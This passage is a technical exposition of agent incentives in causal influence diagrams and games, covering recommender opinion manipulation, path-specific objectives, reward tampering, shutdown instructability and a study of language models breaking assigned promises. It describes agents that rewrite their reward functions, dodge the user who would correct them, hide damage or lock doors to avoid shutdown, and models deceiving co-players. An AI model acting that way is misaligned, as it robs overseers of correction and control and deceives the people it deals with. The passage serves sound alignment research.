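The recurring obstacle is that other decisions can pass along the information an observation would provide. If a helper decision has enough information to work out the result of a hidden coin flip, it can transmit that result in a single bit, and the main decision no longer needs its own observation. Carey and colleagues prevent this by making the hidden message longer than the helper can transmit. In some graphs outside their theorem, adding noise also works. One of their models has an expected utility of 10.99 with the observation and at most 10.95 without it. But when they add two more decisions to that graph, the agent can make those decisions match or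 differ depending on the hidden value. Both are visible at the main decision, so the agent can recover the value by comparing them and obtain the maximum utility of 11 without the observation.

Carey and colleagues conclude that new ideas are needed to overcome this problem. Nobody yet knows whether the remaining conditions of Lee and Bareinboim's criterion are necessary, or whether a sharper criterion could rule out more observations. The complete criterion for soluble diagrams covers only value of information, and van Merwijk and colleagues leave the other three incentives to future work.

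## Removing an incentive by changing the objective

A designer who finds an unwanted incentive in a diagram can look for the path that creates it and change the system so that the path no longer does. The university did this by withholding the school from its grade predictor, which cut the path from race to the prediction. Withholding information can't fix the recommender, because the recommender observes nothing about the user. Its instrumental control incentive on opinion comes from the path post → opinion → click. The platform can't stop posts from affecting opinions, or opinions from affecting clicks, so it has to change what it rewards the recommender for.

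### Rewarding predicted clicks

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. Posts still affect opinions and actual clicks, but neither of these now affects the reward. What does is

post → predicted clicks ← model of the user ← original opinions

The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts the user would like.

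For this to work, the model must predict what the *original* user would click on. Suppose a user reads the first polarising post with a moderate opinion and later posts with a changed one. In a run of ten polarising posts, the click rate is then 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the other nine, which averages 0.56. A model fitted to all ten predicts 0.56 for a polarising post and 0.3 for a calm one, so the recommender chooses polarising posts just as before. The graph does not show this, because the effect of changed opinions is now built into the model's predictions. A model fitted only to first posts predicts 0.2 for a polarising post, so the recommender chooses calm ones. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually.

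Even this fails in our original example, because the user's opinion changes before the click. The platform's logs therefore never show how a user with a moderate opinion reacts to a polarising post.

The platform also has to be careful about retraining, because refitting the model to users whose opinions the recommender has already changed creates a new path from posts, through opinions and training data, to predicted clicks. Freezing the model avoids this, but the model then goes out of date when users' tastes change for other reasons.

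### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise the idea. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs might be delicate, since it may be unethical even to rank them. The market price of an asset might also be delicate, since the law may forbid a trader to influence it deliberately. They aim to remove any incentive to control the delicate part, without having to say what it should be like.

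The designer picks a default action ā and the arrows along which an action's effects should count. The *path-specific objective* for an action a is the change in utility from switching ā to a, when the switch has effects only along those arrows. Everything else behaves as it would have under ā. If the chosen arrows leave the action no route to the delicate variables Z, then maximising this objective amounts to maximising

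$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}],$$

the utility of a when Z takes the value it would have had under ā. The instrumental control incentive isolates the effect through opinion, and this objective keeps everything except that effect.

For the recommender, let the default be the calm post. Opinion then stays moderate whichever post we evaluate, and the choice flips:

| What the recommender maximises | Calm post | Polarising post |
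|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Clicks with opinion as after a calm post | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Clicks with opinion as after a polarising post | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last row shows that the choice of default matters, because with a polarising default the recommender still chooses the polarising post, even though it again has no incentive to influence opinion. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a default policy that the designer trusts. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the delicate state usually evolves, or hold the state at its present value. They classify the frozen user model as an example of the last method. Whichever method the designer uses, the incentive comes back if the imputed value depends on the agent's action.

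An agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts illustrates the resulting behaviour. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path, so it can still respond to the person's position even though it has no incentive to change it.

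Estimating these objectives is harder than defining them. Over several time steps, an experiment generally can't identify the path-specific effect, because some variables lie both on causal paths that should count and on paths that shouldn't. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions. Either way, the designer must first decide which variables to distinguish and which of them are delicate.

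### Accidental influence

Opinions can still change as a side effect, like the family quarrels in the earlier example. Suppose users with moderate opinions clicked on polarising posts 35% of the time instead of 20%. With opinion held at moderate, the polarising post would score 0.35 and the calm one 0.3, so the recommender would show everyone the polarising post and change their opinions.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that their method is meant for delicate states that are also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet, so an agent with no incentive to open it probably won't.

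The paper's experiment shows that a path-specific objective may not stop users' preferences from drifting when stability fails. It used an existing simulation in which recommenders choose articles for ten types of user, and users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Three versions of the objective all slowed the drift, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Accurate recommendations made them drift faster, because an accurate recommender shows people the same topics again and again.

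The authors concede that stability seems hard to prove, although one bad case is enough to disprove it. They think it may be a reasonable assumption for political preferences, which already withstand competing influences. But they also describe a user who is most interested in content that would radicalise them. That situation seems fairly ordinary for a recommender, so removing the incentive is at best a partial solution there.

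### Tampering with rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards for its actions over many steps. A program usually computes these rewards, and a capable agent might interfere with that program or its input data. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a separate graph for each problem. Let A be the agent's action, S the state of the world and R the reward, with subscripts for time steps.

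**Reward function tampering.** The designer wants the agent to earn reward by improving the world, through the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The graph also contains the path A₁ → F₂ → R₂, where F₂ is the reward function in force at step 2. An agent could use this second path by rewriting the program that computes its reward.

**Input tampering.** The reward function takes only an observation O as input, so the intended path is A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂. A second path, A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂, runs through C₂, the way the world is translated into observations. A self-driving car would use this second path if it exploited a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

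The test case for the first problem is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want to give a reward of 1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock. The initial reward function favours rocks, but it is corrected if the agent walks past the user. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the reward for either object. An agent that maximises the reward it observes sets both rewards to 1 and pushes both kinds of object into the goal area. With one rock and one diamond there, it observes a reward of 2, where the designers intended 0.

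One solution is *current reward function optimisation*. At step k, the agent scores all future states with its current reward function, $F_k$, so it maximises $\sum_t R(S_t; F_k)$ rather than $\sum_t R(S_t; F_t)$. F₂ then no longer affects how the agent at step 1 scores the future, which removes the path A₁ → F₂ → R₂.

A longer path remains, A₁ → F₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃, because the later reward function determines the agent's later actions. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to preserve its current function. In the grid, it avoids both the tiles and the user, and keeps gathering rocks. Another version of the agent plans as though its current function will also govern its later actions. It has no incentive to influence the function, so it doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user. The user then corrects its reward function, and it gathers diamonds. But this agent also won't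 protect its reward function from accidental damage.

Even this second version assumes that certain arrows are missing from the graph. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or systems can read it, the agent may have a reason to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Another approach is to score the agent with the reward function that would have resulted if a safe policy had been acting all along. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this is a path-specific objective with a default policy. The agent can then plan for corrections without resisting them, but it still has an incentive to find out what the corrections would be, perhaps by interrogating the user forcefully.

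None of this prevents input tampering. Even a perfectly protected reward function will reward the agent for taping pictures of diamonds to the camera lens. Everitt and colleagues discuss applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, since those beliefs can include how the pictures got there. This works only if the reward function can interpret the beliefs correctly, and someone still has to specify a good reward function.

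### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The methods above begin with an agent that pursues a reward and then remove particular causal paths. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a system that makes predictions and has no stake in their consequences. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a prior and a fixed dataset. Training may penalise a wrong prediction about the future, but it must never favour one predictor over another because of what would happen if people used its predictions. This rules out choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, since a predictor can raise that accuracy by making its own predictions come true.

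They call the requirement *consequence-invariance*. Let σ be any relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

for every question y and context x. A training objective is invariant if it gives Q and its relabelled version the same score, and a training process is invariant if relabelling doesn't change the probabilities of its updates. The proposal requires invariance of the objective and the process. A partly trained predictor will almost certainly violate it through ordinary lopsided errors.

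One of their examples is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where the published forecast influences the move. Suppose the number moves up with whatever probability is forecast, as long as that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could then steer the number towards 5 by forecasting "up" with probability 3/4 whenever it is below 5, and 1/4 whenever it is above. But swapping up and down is one of the permitted relabellings. An invariant predictor that forecasts "up" with probability 3/4 at −3 must therefore forecast it with probability 1/4 at 3, so it can't steer towards 5 from both places. It could still steer towards 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

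A guardrail withholds any prediction whose release would, by the predictor's own estimate, raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise those odds beyond a set limit. The safety theorem bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

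To define R, we sort the predictors that training might start from into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the bound would be one in ten million.

The proof needs little more than a finite C, so the strength of the result depends on the arguments that C and R are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random predictors rarely make. For C, they argue that consequence-invariant training provides no signal favouring the dangerous predictors and could favour them only by accident. They also assume that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to cause a particular outcome. These arguments are plausible, but they don't give a numerical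 value for C or R.

The paper acknowledges several limitations. Consequence-invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and the exact relationship between its formal definition and the informal ban on rewarding consequences is unresolved. The posterior itself may not identify a hazard if the data contain too little about it. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, several interacting predictors or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

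### Responding to a shutdown instruction

A response incentive on a shutdown instruction is worth keeping, but it means only that every optimal policy responds to the instruction in at least one case. The response may be rare, and it may not be the intended one. For example, a robot that locks the door when told to stop is still responding to the instruction.

A less perverse robot can also disobey. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for harmless work, −1 for harmful work and 0 for stopping. It sees the instruction and the reading from a damage sensor. After a "stop", the chance of harm is 0.8 if the sensor reports damage and 0.3 if it doesn't. Without a "stop", harm is unlikely whatever the sensor reads. When told to stop, the robot expects a reward of −0.6 from working if the sensor reports damage, so it stops. If the sensor doesn't report damage, it expects 0.4, so it keeps working.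 Every optimal policy therefore responds to the instruction but disobeys it whenever the sensor doesn't report damage. The robot treats the instruction as evidence, much as the robot does in the off-switch game, a model of a robot and a person who can turn it off.

Obedience is stronger, because it requires the robot to stop whenever it is told to. But an obedient robot might hide the damage so that nobody tells it to stop, much as the agent in the grid avoided the user. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) defines a stricter property, shutdown instructability, which requires the agent to follow shutdown instructions without inappropriately influencing whether the human gives them.

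## Equilibrium: what rational play means when several agents choose

A robot's best policy may depend on when its operator will tell it to stop, and the operator's best policy depends on what the robot will do if nobody stops it. The single-agent definitions treat an incentive as something that all optimal policies have in common. With two agents, we can't say which policies are optimal for one until we know the other's policy. Game theorists therefore look for equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which each agent's policy is optimal given the others'. They use several kinds of equilibrium because this simplest definition admits some combinations that nobody would expect to see.

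### Games as trees

An extensive-form game is a tree showing who moves, in what order, and what they know. Play begins at the root. At a chance node, fixed probabilities determine the branch, and at a decision node, an agent chooses it. Each path ends at a leaf, which lists a payoff for every agent. An *information set* is a group of decision nodes that an agent can't tell apart, so the agent must use the same rule at all of them. In an influence diagram, a missing information link has the same effect.

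Hammond and colleagues, in their paper on games, use the example of a job market. Chance makes a worker hard-working or lazy. She knows which she is and decides whether to get a degree. A firm's automated hiring system sees whether she has a degree, but not her temperament, and decides whether to hire her. A job is worth 5 to her, and a degree costs her 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. Each cell gives the worker's payoff and then the firm's:

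| Worker | Firm hires | Firm rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-working, degree | 4, 3 | −1, −1 |
| Hard-working, no degree | 5, 3 | 0, −1 |
| Lazy, degree | 3, −2 | −2, 0 |
| Lazy, no degree | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

The firm decides at four nodes in the tree, but it has only two information sets, one for graduates and one for everyone else.

### Best responses and dominance

A policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give the agent a higher expected payoff against the policies the others are using. Let q be the chance that an applicant is hard-working, given what the firm can see. The firm should hire if

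$$3q - 2(1-q) \ge -q,$$

which simplifies to q ≥ 1/3. But q depends on which workers choose to study, so the firm can't find its best response without knowing the workers' policy.

In some games an agent can choose its best policy without knowing what the others will do. One policy *strictly dominates* another if it does better whatever the other agents choose. Suppose three diners have agreed to split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. Whatever the others order, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 2 to her share of the bill, so ordering it strictly dominates ordering the cheap one. If all three order it, each ends up with 2 after paying, but each would have had 3 if they had all ordered the cheap dish. These numbers come from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues,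 2026), which uses the game to test language models.

Dominance rules out predictions in which an agent passes up a certain gain. It requires no assumptions about the other agents but often leaves many possibilities open. In the job market, no policy dominates all the others for either side.

### Nash equilibrium in the job market

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent would gain by changing its policy alone.

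One such prediction is that hard workers study, lazy ones don't, and the firm hires only graduates, so the degree separates the two kinds of worker. The firm has no reason to change its hiring rule, but a lazy worker gets 0 and could get 5 − 2 = 3 by studying. Studying would have to reduce her payoff by at least 5 for the separation to last.

Suppose that 20% of workers are hard-working. If they all study and a share s of the lazy workers do too, the chance that a graduate is hard-working is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8s). The firm is indifferent between hiring and rejecting graduates when this equals 1/3, which happens at s = 0.5. Half of the lazy workers will study only if they are indifferent between studying and not studying. If the firm hires a share r of graduates and nobody else, a lazy worker expects 5r − 2 from studying and 0 from not studying. These are equal when r = 0.4. A hard worker then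 expects 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 from studying, so she studies. The firm rejects everyone without a degree because they are all lazy.

In equilibrium, half of the lazy workers study, and the firm hires 40% of graduates. Each side's randomising keeps the other side indifferent between its options. The firm's hiring rate therefore depends on how much a degree reduces the lazy worker's payoff. If it reduced her payoff by 3, the firm would have to hire 60% of graduates to keep her indifferent. The firm averages −0.2 per applicant, the same as if it rejected everyone.

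In another equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm rejects everybody. Without degrees to go by, an applicant has a 20% chance of being hard-working, which is less than 1/3. A degree doesn't help if the firm rejects graduates as well, so no worker wants one. The firm's policy could even be to hire up to 20% of any graduates who appeared, and still nobody would be tempted to study. With 20% hard workers, there are no other equilibria.

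Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if agents can randomise over complete plans. Hammond and colleagues note that an equilibrium may not exist if agents randomise separately at each decision and forget what they knew or did earlier.

### Threats, beliefs and mistakes

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give an example in which one side threatens to retaliate against any attack. The deterrer either means it or is bluffing, and the adversary either attacks or holds back. The deterrer's payoff comes first:

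| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Committed to retaliate | −1000, −1000 | 1, −1 |
| Bluffing | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the adversary can see whether the threat is real before deciding. In one Nash equilibrium, the adversary's policy is to attack either way, so the deterrer bluffs. But if the deterrer did commit, the adversary would lose 1000 by attacking and only 1 by holding back. The adversary's policy is a best response only because the deterrer never commits.

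A *subgame* is a part of the tree that starts at a single node, contains everything after it and doesn't split any information set. In a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, the policies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which rules out threats like this one. Vonk and colleagues find three Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises, and only one of them is subgame perfect. In that equilibrium, the deterrer commits, and the adversary attacks a bluffer but not a committed deterrer.

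Subgame perfection doesn't help in the job market game. Each of the firm's information sets contains both hard-working and lazy workers, so no subgame can start there. Suppose a degree taught even lazy workers enough to be worth 1 to the firm. Hiring a graduate would then be better than rejecting her, whatever the firm believed about her temperament. Yet rejecting all graduates could still be part of a Nash equilibrium in which nobody studies, because the firm would never meet a graduate.

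*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* removes this prediction. It requires each agent to have a belief at every information set about which node it is at, and to act optimally given that belief. Wherever the policies make an information set possible, the beliefs there must follow from the policies by Bayes' rule. In the changed game, the firm must therefore hire graduates, and a hard worker would study. In the original game, the equilibrium in which nobody studies remains. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the firm should believe about a graduate when nobody was expected to study, so it may believe that she is probably lazy.

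*Trembling-hand perfect equilibrium* restricts such responses by supposing that every agent occasionally makes a mistake. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in games where agents must take every action with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) applies this to two security agencies deciding whether to launch cyberattacks on each other. Peace is a Nash equilibrium because an agency gains nothing by attacking a peaceful rival. But attacking is better if there is any chance that the rival will attack, even by accident. Only mutual attack is therefore trembling-hand perfect, although both agencies would be better off at peace.

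The equilibrium in which nobody studies also survives this test. If hard and lazy workers are equally likely to get a degree by mistake, 20% of these graduates are hard-working, and the firm is right to reject them. But a hard worker gains from a degree whenever the firm hires more than 20% of graduates, while a lazy worker gains only if it hires more than 40%. So perhaps the firm should suspect that an unexpected graduate is hard-working, in which case it would hire her and the equilibrium would no longer hold. Some stronger refinements build on this argument.

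### Acting on a shared signal

*Correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, allows outcomes that independent choices can't produce. Each agent receives a recommendation from an outside source, such as a traffic light, and does best by following it as long as the others follow theirs.

Suppose the deterrer and the adversary choose at the same time. In one Nash equilibrium, each takes its aggressive option with probability 0.001. Both therefore do so with probability 0.000001, and if both do, each loses 1000. A mediator can remove this risk by telling each side privately what to do. With probability 0.998 it tells both to back down, with probability 0.001 it tells only the deterrer to be aggressive, and with probability 0.001 it tells only the adversary to be aggressive.

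An agent that hears "back down" knows there is slightly more than one chance in a thousand that the other agent heard "be aggressive". Disobeying would gain it 1 if the other agent is backing down and lose it 999 if not, so obeying is slightly better. An agent that hears "be aggressive" knows that the other agent is backing down, so it also does better by obeying. Both therefore follow their instructions, and disaster never happens. Software agents could get such signals from a coordinating program or a shared random number.

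### When several equilibria exist

Now suppose that half of all workers are hard-working. Hammond and colleagues find three kinds of equilibrium:

| Who studies | Whom the firm hires | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Everyone without a degree, and graduates at any rate | 5 |
| Half of the hard workers | All graduates and 80% of the others | 4 |
| Everybody | All graduates and at most 60% of the others | 3.5 |

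Whether a worker has an incentive to study depends on which equilibrium she is in. In the first, a degree is a waste of effort. The second is the only one where her decision depends on her temperament, because in the third even a lazy worker needs a degree. The firm's average payoff is 0.5 per applicant in all three, so we can't use its preferences to predict which equilibrium will occur.

Hammond and colleagues answer questions about such a game with a set of values, one for each equilibrium consistent with what we have observed. If we ask how well off a worker who went to university is on average, the answer is 4 or 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. The first equilibrium is excluded because nobody goes to university in it. One can also ask what holds in every equilibrium, just as the single-agent definitions are based on what holds for every optimal policy. This is more cautious, but there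 may be little that holds in every equilibrium.

Trained systems may reach different equilibria depending on where they start. If 20% of workers are hard-working, a firm that begins by rejecting nearly all graduates makes studying unprofitable for everyone. Workers stop studying, and the firm has no reason to change its policy.

### Do trained systems reach equilibrium?

To reason their way to an equilibrium, agents must know the payoffs and probabilities, know that the others know them, and so on. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's parameters, and acknowledge that relaxing this assumption would add complications. In the job market example, a worker who wrongly thinks that the firm expects half of its applicants to be hard-working may skip the degree and then fail to get a job.

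The usual reply is that training can replace this reasoning. If several agents train together until none can do better by changing only its own policy, they are in a Nash equilibrium whether or not they know anything about the game. But agents learn only about situations that come up in training, so a firm that never meets a graduate can't learn how to treat one. Random exploration helps with this, much as trembles do in theory, but not when a finished system meets agents it didn't train with.

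Trained systems also rarely optimise exactly. Hammond and colleagues point out that we can allow for this by requiring only that no agent could gain more than some small amount by changing its policy. This weaker condition still rules out outcomes in which an agent could gain much more by changing its policy. Full separation, for instance, would require lazy workers to overlook a gain of 3.

A second objection is that learning may never settle. In one equilibrium, half of the lazy workers study and the firm hires 40% of graduates. If play starts near this point but the firm hires slightly more than 40%, more lazy workers study, fewer than a third of graduates are hard-working, and the firm hires fewer. Once it hires fewer than 40%, fewer lazy workers study, the pool of graduates improves, and the firm hires more again. If both sides keep adjusting in very small steps, each in proportion to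 what it would gain, the two rates circle around 50% and 40% without getting any closer.

Over a full cycle, though, the rates average exactly 50% and 40%. More generally, when agents learn until they have no regrets, meaning that none would have done better by replacing one action with another throughout, the long-run frequencies of their joint play approach the set of correlated equilibria. These results are more useful for predicting averages than for predicting what a system will do next week.

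Copies of a single model raise a different problem because a copy may be unable to change its policy alone, and Nash equilibrium is defined by what an agent could gain by doing so. Suppose three players have 5 tokens each, and a pool multiplies contributions by 1.5 and splits them equally. Each token returns only 0.5 to the player who contributes it, so contributing nothing is dominant and everyone ends with 5. If the players are copies that always act alike, contributing everything leaves each with 7.5.

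Copies with a shared policy and a shared goal can be modelled as one agent making several decisions. If they have different goals or see different inputs, they may act differently, and the ordinary analysis, treating each copy as a separate agent, becomes more reasonable. Training that rewards each copy for its own payoff and treats the other copies' actions as fixed pushes the shared policy towards contributing nothing.

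### Language models and broken promises

Shi and colleagues tested how closely language models follow payoffs when they have made a public promise. They told a model what it and the other players had announced, and asked for its actual choice. There were six games:

| Game | Payoffs | Best choice if the others keep their word |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does | Volunteer only if nobody else will |
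| Diner's dilemma | As in the example of the shared bill | Order the expensive dish |
| El Farol bar | 0 for staying at home; 10 for going if fewer than half go, otherwise −5 | Go only if the bar will stay under half |
| Tragedy of the commons | Each player keeps a catch of 0 to 5 fish, unless the total exceeds three per player and all get 0 | Catch as many as the lake allows, up to 5 |
| Public goods | As in the example of the pooled tokens | Contribute nothing |
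| Weakest link | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own, on a scale of 0 to 5 | Match the lowest effort among the others |

They define a player's *deception incentive* as the most it could gain by breaking its promise while everyone else keeps theirs:

$$\Gamma_i = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^{\text{pub}}) - u_i(a^{\text{pub}}).$$

Here $a^{\text{pub}}$ is the set of announced actions, $a_{-i}^{\text{pub}}$ is the other players' part, and $u_i$ is player i's payoff. The announcements form a Nash equilibrium exactly when nobody has a deception incentive. But each player's incentive is calculated assuming that the others keep their promises. If three players all promise to volunteer, each could gain 1 by backing out alone, but if all three back out, each gets −5.

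The study covered nine models released in 2024 and 2025, in groups of three to five players. On average, they broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Models took opportunities to gain without harming the group 72.9% of the time, and opportunities to gain at the group's expense 38.4% of the time. A perfect payoff maximiser would show some of the same gap, so not all of it can be attributed to restraint. In the weakest-link game, for example, a player can sometimes gain from a deviation that hurts the group, but a harmless deviation always gives a higher payoff.

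The researchers assigned these promises to the models and told the models in the prompts to maximise their payout. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. That seems less certain, since a model that chose its own promise might choose one it meant to keep.

We also can't learn much from the overall rate about how well payoffs predict behaviour. A player who maximises its payoff and trusts the others ignores its own announcement. Since the study tried every possible announcement, such a player would break its promise in half of the cases with two options and five sixths of those with six, or 66.7% on average. A player who chose at random would have the same rate. To distinguish the two, we need to know whether breaking the promise increased the player's payoff.

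In five of the six three-player games, GPT-5-mini broke its promise whenever it could gain by doing so and never otherwise. In the fishing game, about a fifth of its broken promises brought it no gain. GPT-5.1 reviewed the reasoning behind the broken promises and found no mention of the announcement in 83% of GPT-5-mini's cases and in about half of all cases. The prompt had asked only for brief reasoning, so the models may have considered more than they wrote.

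DeepSeek-v3.2 broke its promise equally often in the three-player diner's dilemma, but always by switching to the cheap dish, which lowered its own payoff and helped the others. Payoffs predicted Qwen3-30B's behaviour even less well. With three players, it always kept its promise to contribute to the public pool, although contributing less would have earned it more, and it always broke its promise about the bar, which lowered its payoff half of the time. An analyst who knew only the payoffs would have predicted GPT-5-mini's behaviour almost perfectly but been wrong about DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-30B.

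## Causal games: interventions when agents adapt

Suppose a government sends every worker in the job market example to university. An ordinary causal model predicts the effect by replacing the workers' policy and leaving everything else unchanged, including the firm's hiring rule. This assumes that changing how one variable is set doesn't change how any other variable is set. That is reasonable for lawns and sprinklers, but a firm that hears about the scheme will probably reconsider what it can infer from an applicant's degree.

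To predict the effects of an intervention on a game, we need to know which policies will change in response. Hammond and colleagues (2023) build a model that includes these responses.

### Diagrams with several agents

A multi-agent influence diagram is an influence diagram whose decisions and utilities belong to several agents. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed these diagrams in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2003) to represent and solve games efficiently.

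A causal game of the job market needs five nodes: the worker's temperament T, the worker's choice S of whether to study, the firm's hiring decision H, and the payoffs W for the worker and F for the firm. The arrows T → S and S → H mean that the worker observes T and the firm observes S. The worker's payoff depends on T, S and H, while the firm's depends only on T and H.

A *causal game* is a multi-agent influence diagram in which every arrow is causal, whatever policies the agents choose, so we can compute the effects of interventions. Koller and Milch's version doesn't require arrows between chance variables to be causal. A *structural* causal game also has functions and noise terms, so we can compute counterfactuals.

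### Which policies depend on which

One decision is *strategically relevant* to another if changing the policy at the first can make a previously optimal policy at the second no longer optimal. Koller and Milch give a graphical test for this. To check whether decision D′ is relevant to agent i's decision D, we add a parent Π′ to D′ to represent its policy. D′ can be relevant to D if and only if

$$\Pi' \not\perp U^i_D \mid \mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\},$$

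where $U^i_D$ is the set of agent i's utilities downstream of D. The test resembles the one for requisite observations, but asks whether the agent would benefit from knowing a policy instead of a variable.

In the job market, the path from the workers' policy to the firm's payoff is Π′ → S ← T → F. This path is open because the firm observes the collider S. The firm can't infer an applicant's temperament from her degree without knowing which workers study. In the other direction, the path from the firm's policy through H to W is open because the worker chooses before she learns the hiring decision. Each policy is therefore relevant to the other, so we have to solve for both together.

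Now suppose the job requires knowledge that only graduates have. The firm gains 1 by hiring a graduate, loses 1 by hiring anyone else and gets 0 by rejecting an applicant, whatever her temperament. We therefore replace the arrow T → F with S → F. Once the firm knows whether the applicant has a degree, its payoff from hiring or rejecting her doesn't depend on the workers' policy. We can first work out that the firm should hire only graduates, and then that workers should study.

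A *mechanised graph* adds these dependencies to the diagram. It has an extra node for each policy and for each table of probabilities or payoffs, with an arrow to the variable it governs. Other arrows show which of these new nodes each policy depends on. In the original job market, arrows run in both directions between the two policies, so the graph contains a loop. The worker's payoffs have an arrow to her own policy but not to the firm's. They still affect the firm's policy through hers, which is why the firm's hiring rate in the earlier equilibrium depended on how much a degree costs a lazy worker.

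The modeller must also specify how agents choose. Hammond and colleagues attach a *rationality relation* to each policy node. This relation lists the policies the agent might choose given everything the node depends on, including more than one if the agent is indifferent between them. If each agent has one decision and always chooses a best response, the combinations of policies that satisfy every relation are the Nash equilibria. A looser relation can represent agents that optimise only approximately.

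### Before and after the agents choose

A *post-policy intervention* changes a variable after the agents have chosen their policies. A *pre-policy intervention* changes a policy or a table beforehand, and the other agents know about the change when they choose theirs.

Suppose 20% of workers are hard-working, and consider the equilibrium in which all the hard-working workers and half of the lazy ones study. The firm hires 40% of graduates and nobody else. The government then sends everyone to university.

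| | Workers hired | Worker's average payoff | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Firm has already fixed its rule | 40% | 0.2 | −0.52 |
| Firm knows beforehand | 0% | −1.8 | −0.2 |

If the firm has already fixed its rule, it treats every graduate as having a one in three chance of being hard-working, and hires 40% of them. The true chance is now 20%, so it hires too many lazy workers. If the firm knows about the change before it sets its rule, it hires no one, because 20% is below the one third needed to make hiring worthwhile, and the workers have paid for degrees that don't get them hired.

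In another equilibrium, nobody studies and the firm would hire at most 20% of any graduates who appeared. If everyone is sent to university after the firm has fixed that rule, at most 20% of workers are hired. The answer to the post-policy question is therefore either 40% or anything from 0% to 20%, depending on the equilibrium. The answer to the pre-policy question is 0%, whichever equilibrium was played before the intervention.

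The two interventions differ in who knows about the change, not in when it happens. Even if the government announced its scheme years ahead, a hiring system trained on earlier applicants would apply its old rule until somebody retrained it.

Knowing about an intervention can also lead the firm to hire more people. Hammond and colleagues consider a lottery that sends a random half of workers to university when half of all workers are hard-working. A degree is then unrelated to temperament, so a firm that knows about the lottery hires everyone. The workers' average payoff is 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25. Workers do not study at random like this in any equilibrium of the original game, so we could not have estimated the effect by observing cases where they did.

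The same distinction matters for value of information. A single agent can't lose by observing more, because it can ignore what it sees, but an agent in a game with others can lose if they know what it will see. In the deterrence example, if neither side sees the other's choice, the adversary's payoff is 1, −1 or roughly 0, depending on the equilibrium. If the adversary can see whether the deterrer has committed, and the deterrer knows this, the deterrer commits in the only subgame perfect equilibrium and the adversary gets −1. Gaining this ability secretly, after the deterrer had fixed its policy, would not have made the adversary worse off.

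### Counterfactuals in games

To work out whether a worker who didn't study would have got a job if the government had sent her to university, we first infer whether she is lazy. In the equilibrium where half of the lazy workers study, only lazy workers skip university, so she must be lazy. If the firm's hiring rule had stayed the same, she would have had a 40% chance of a job and an expected payoff of 5 × 0.4 − 2 = 0.

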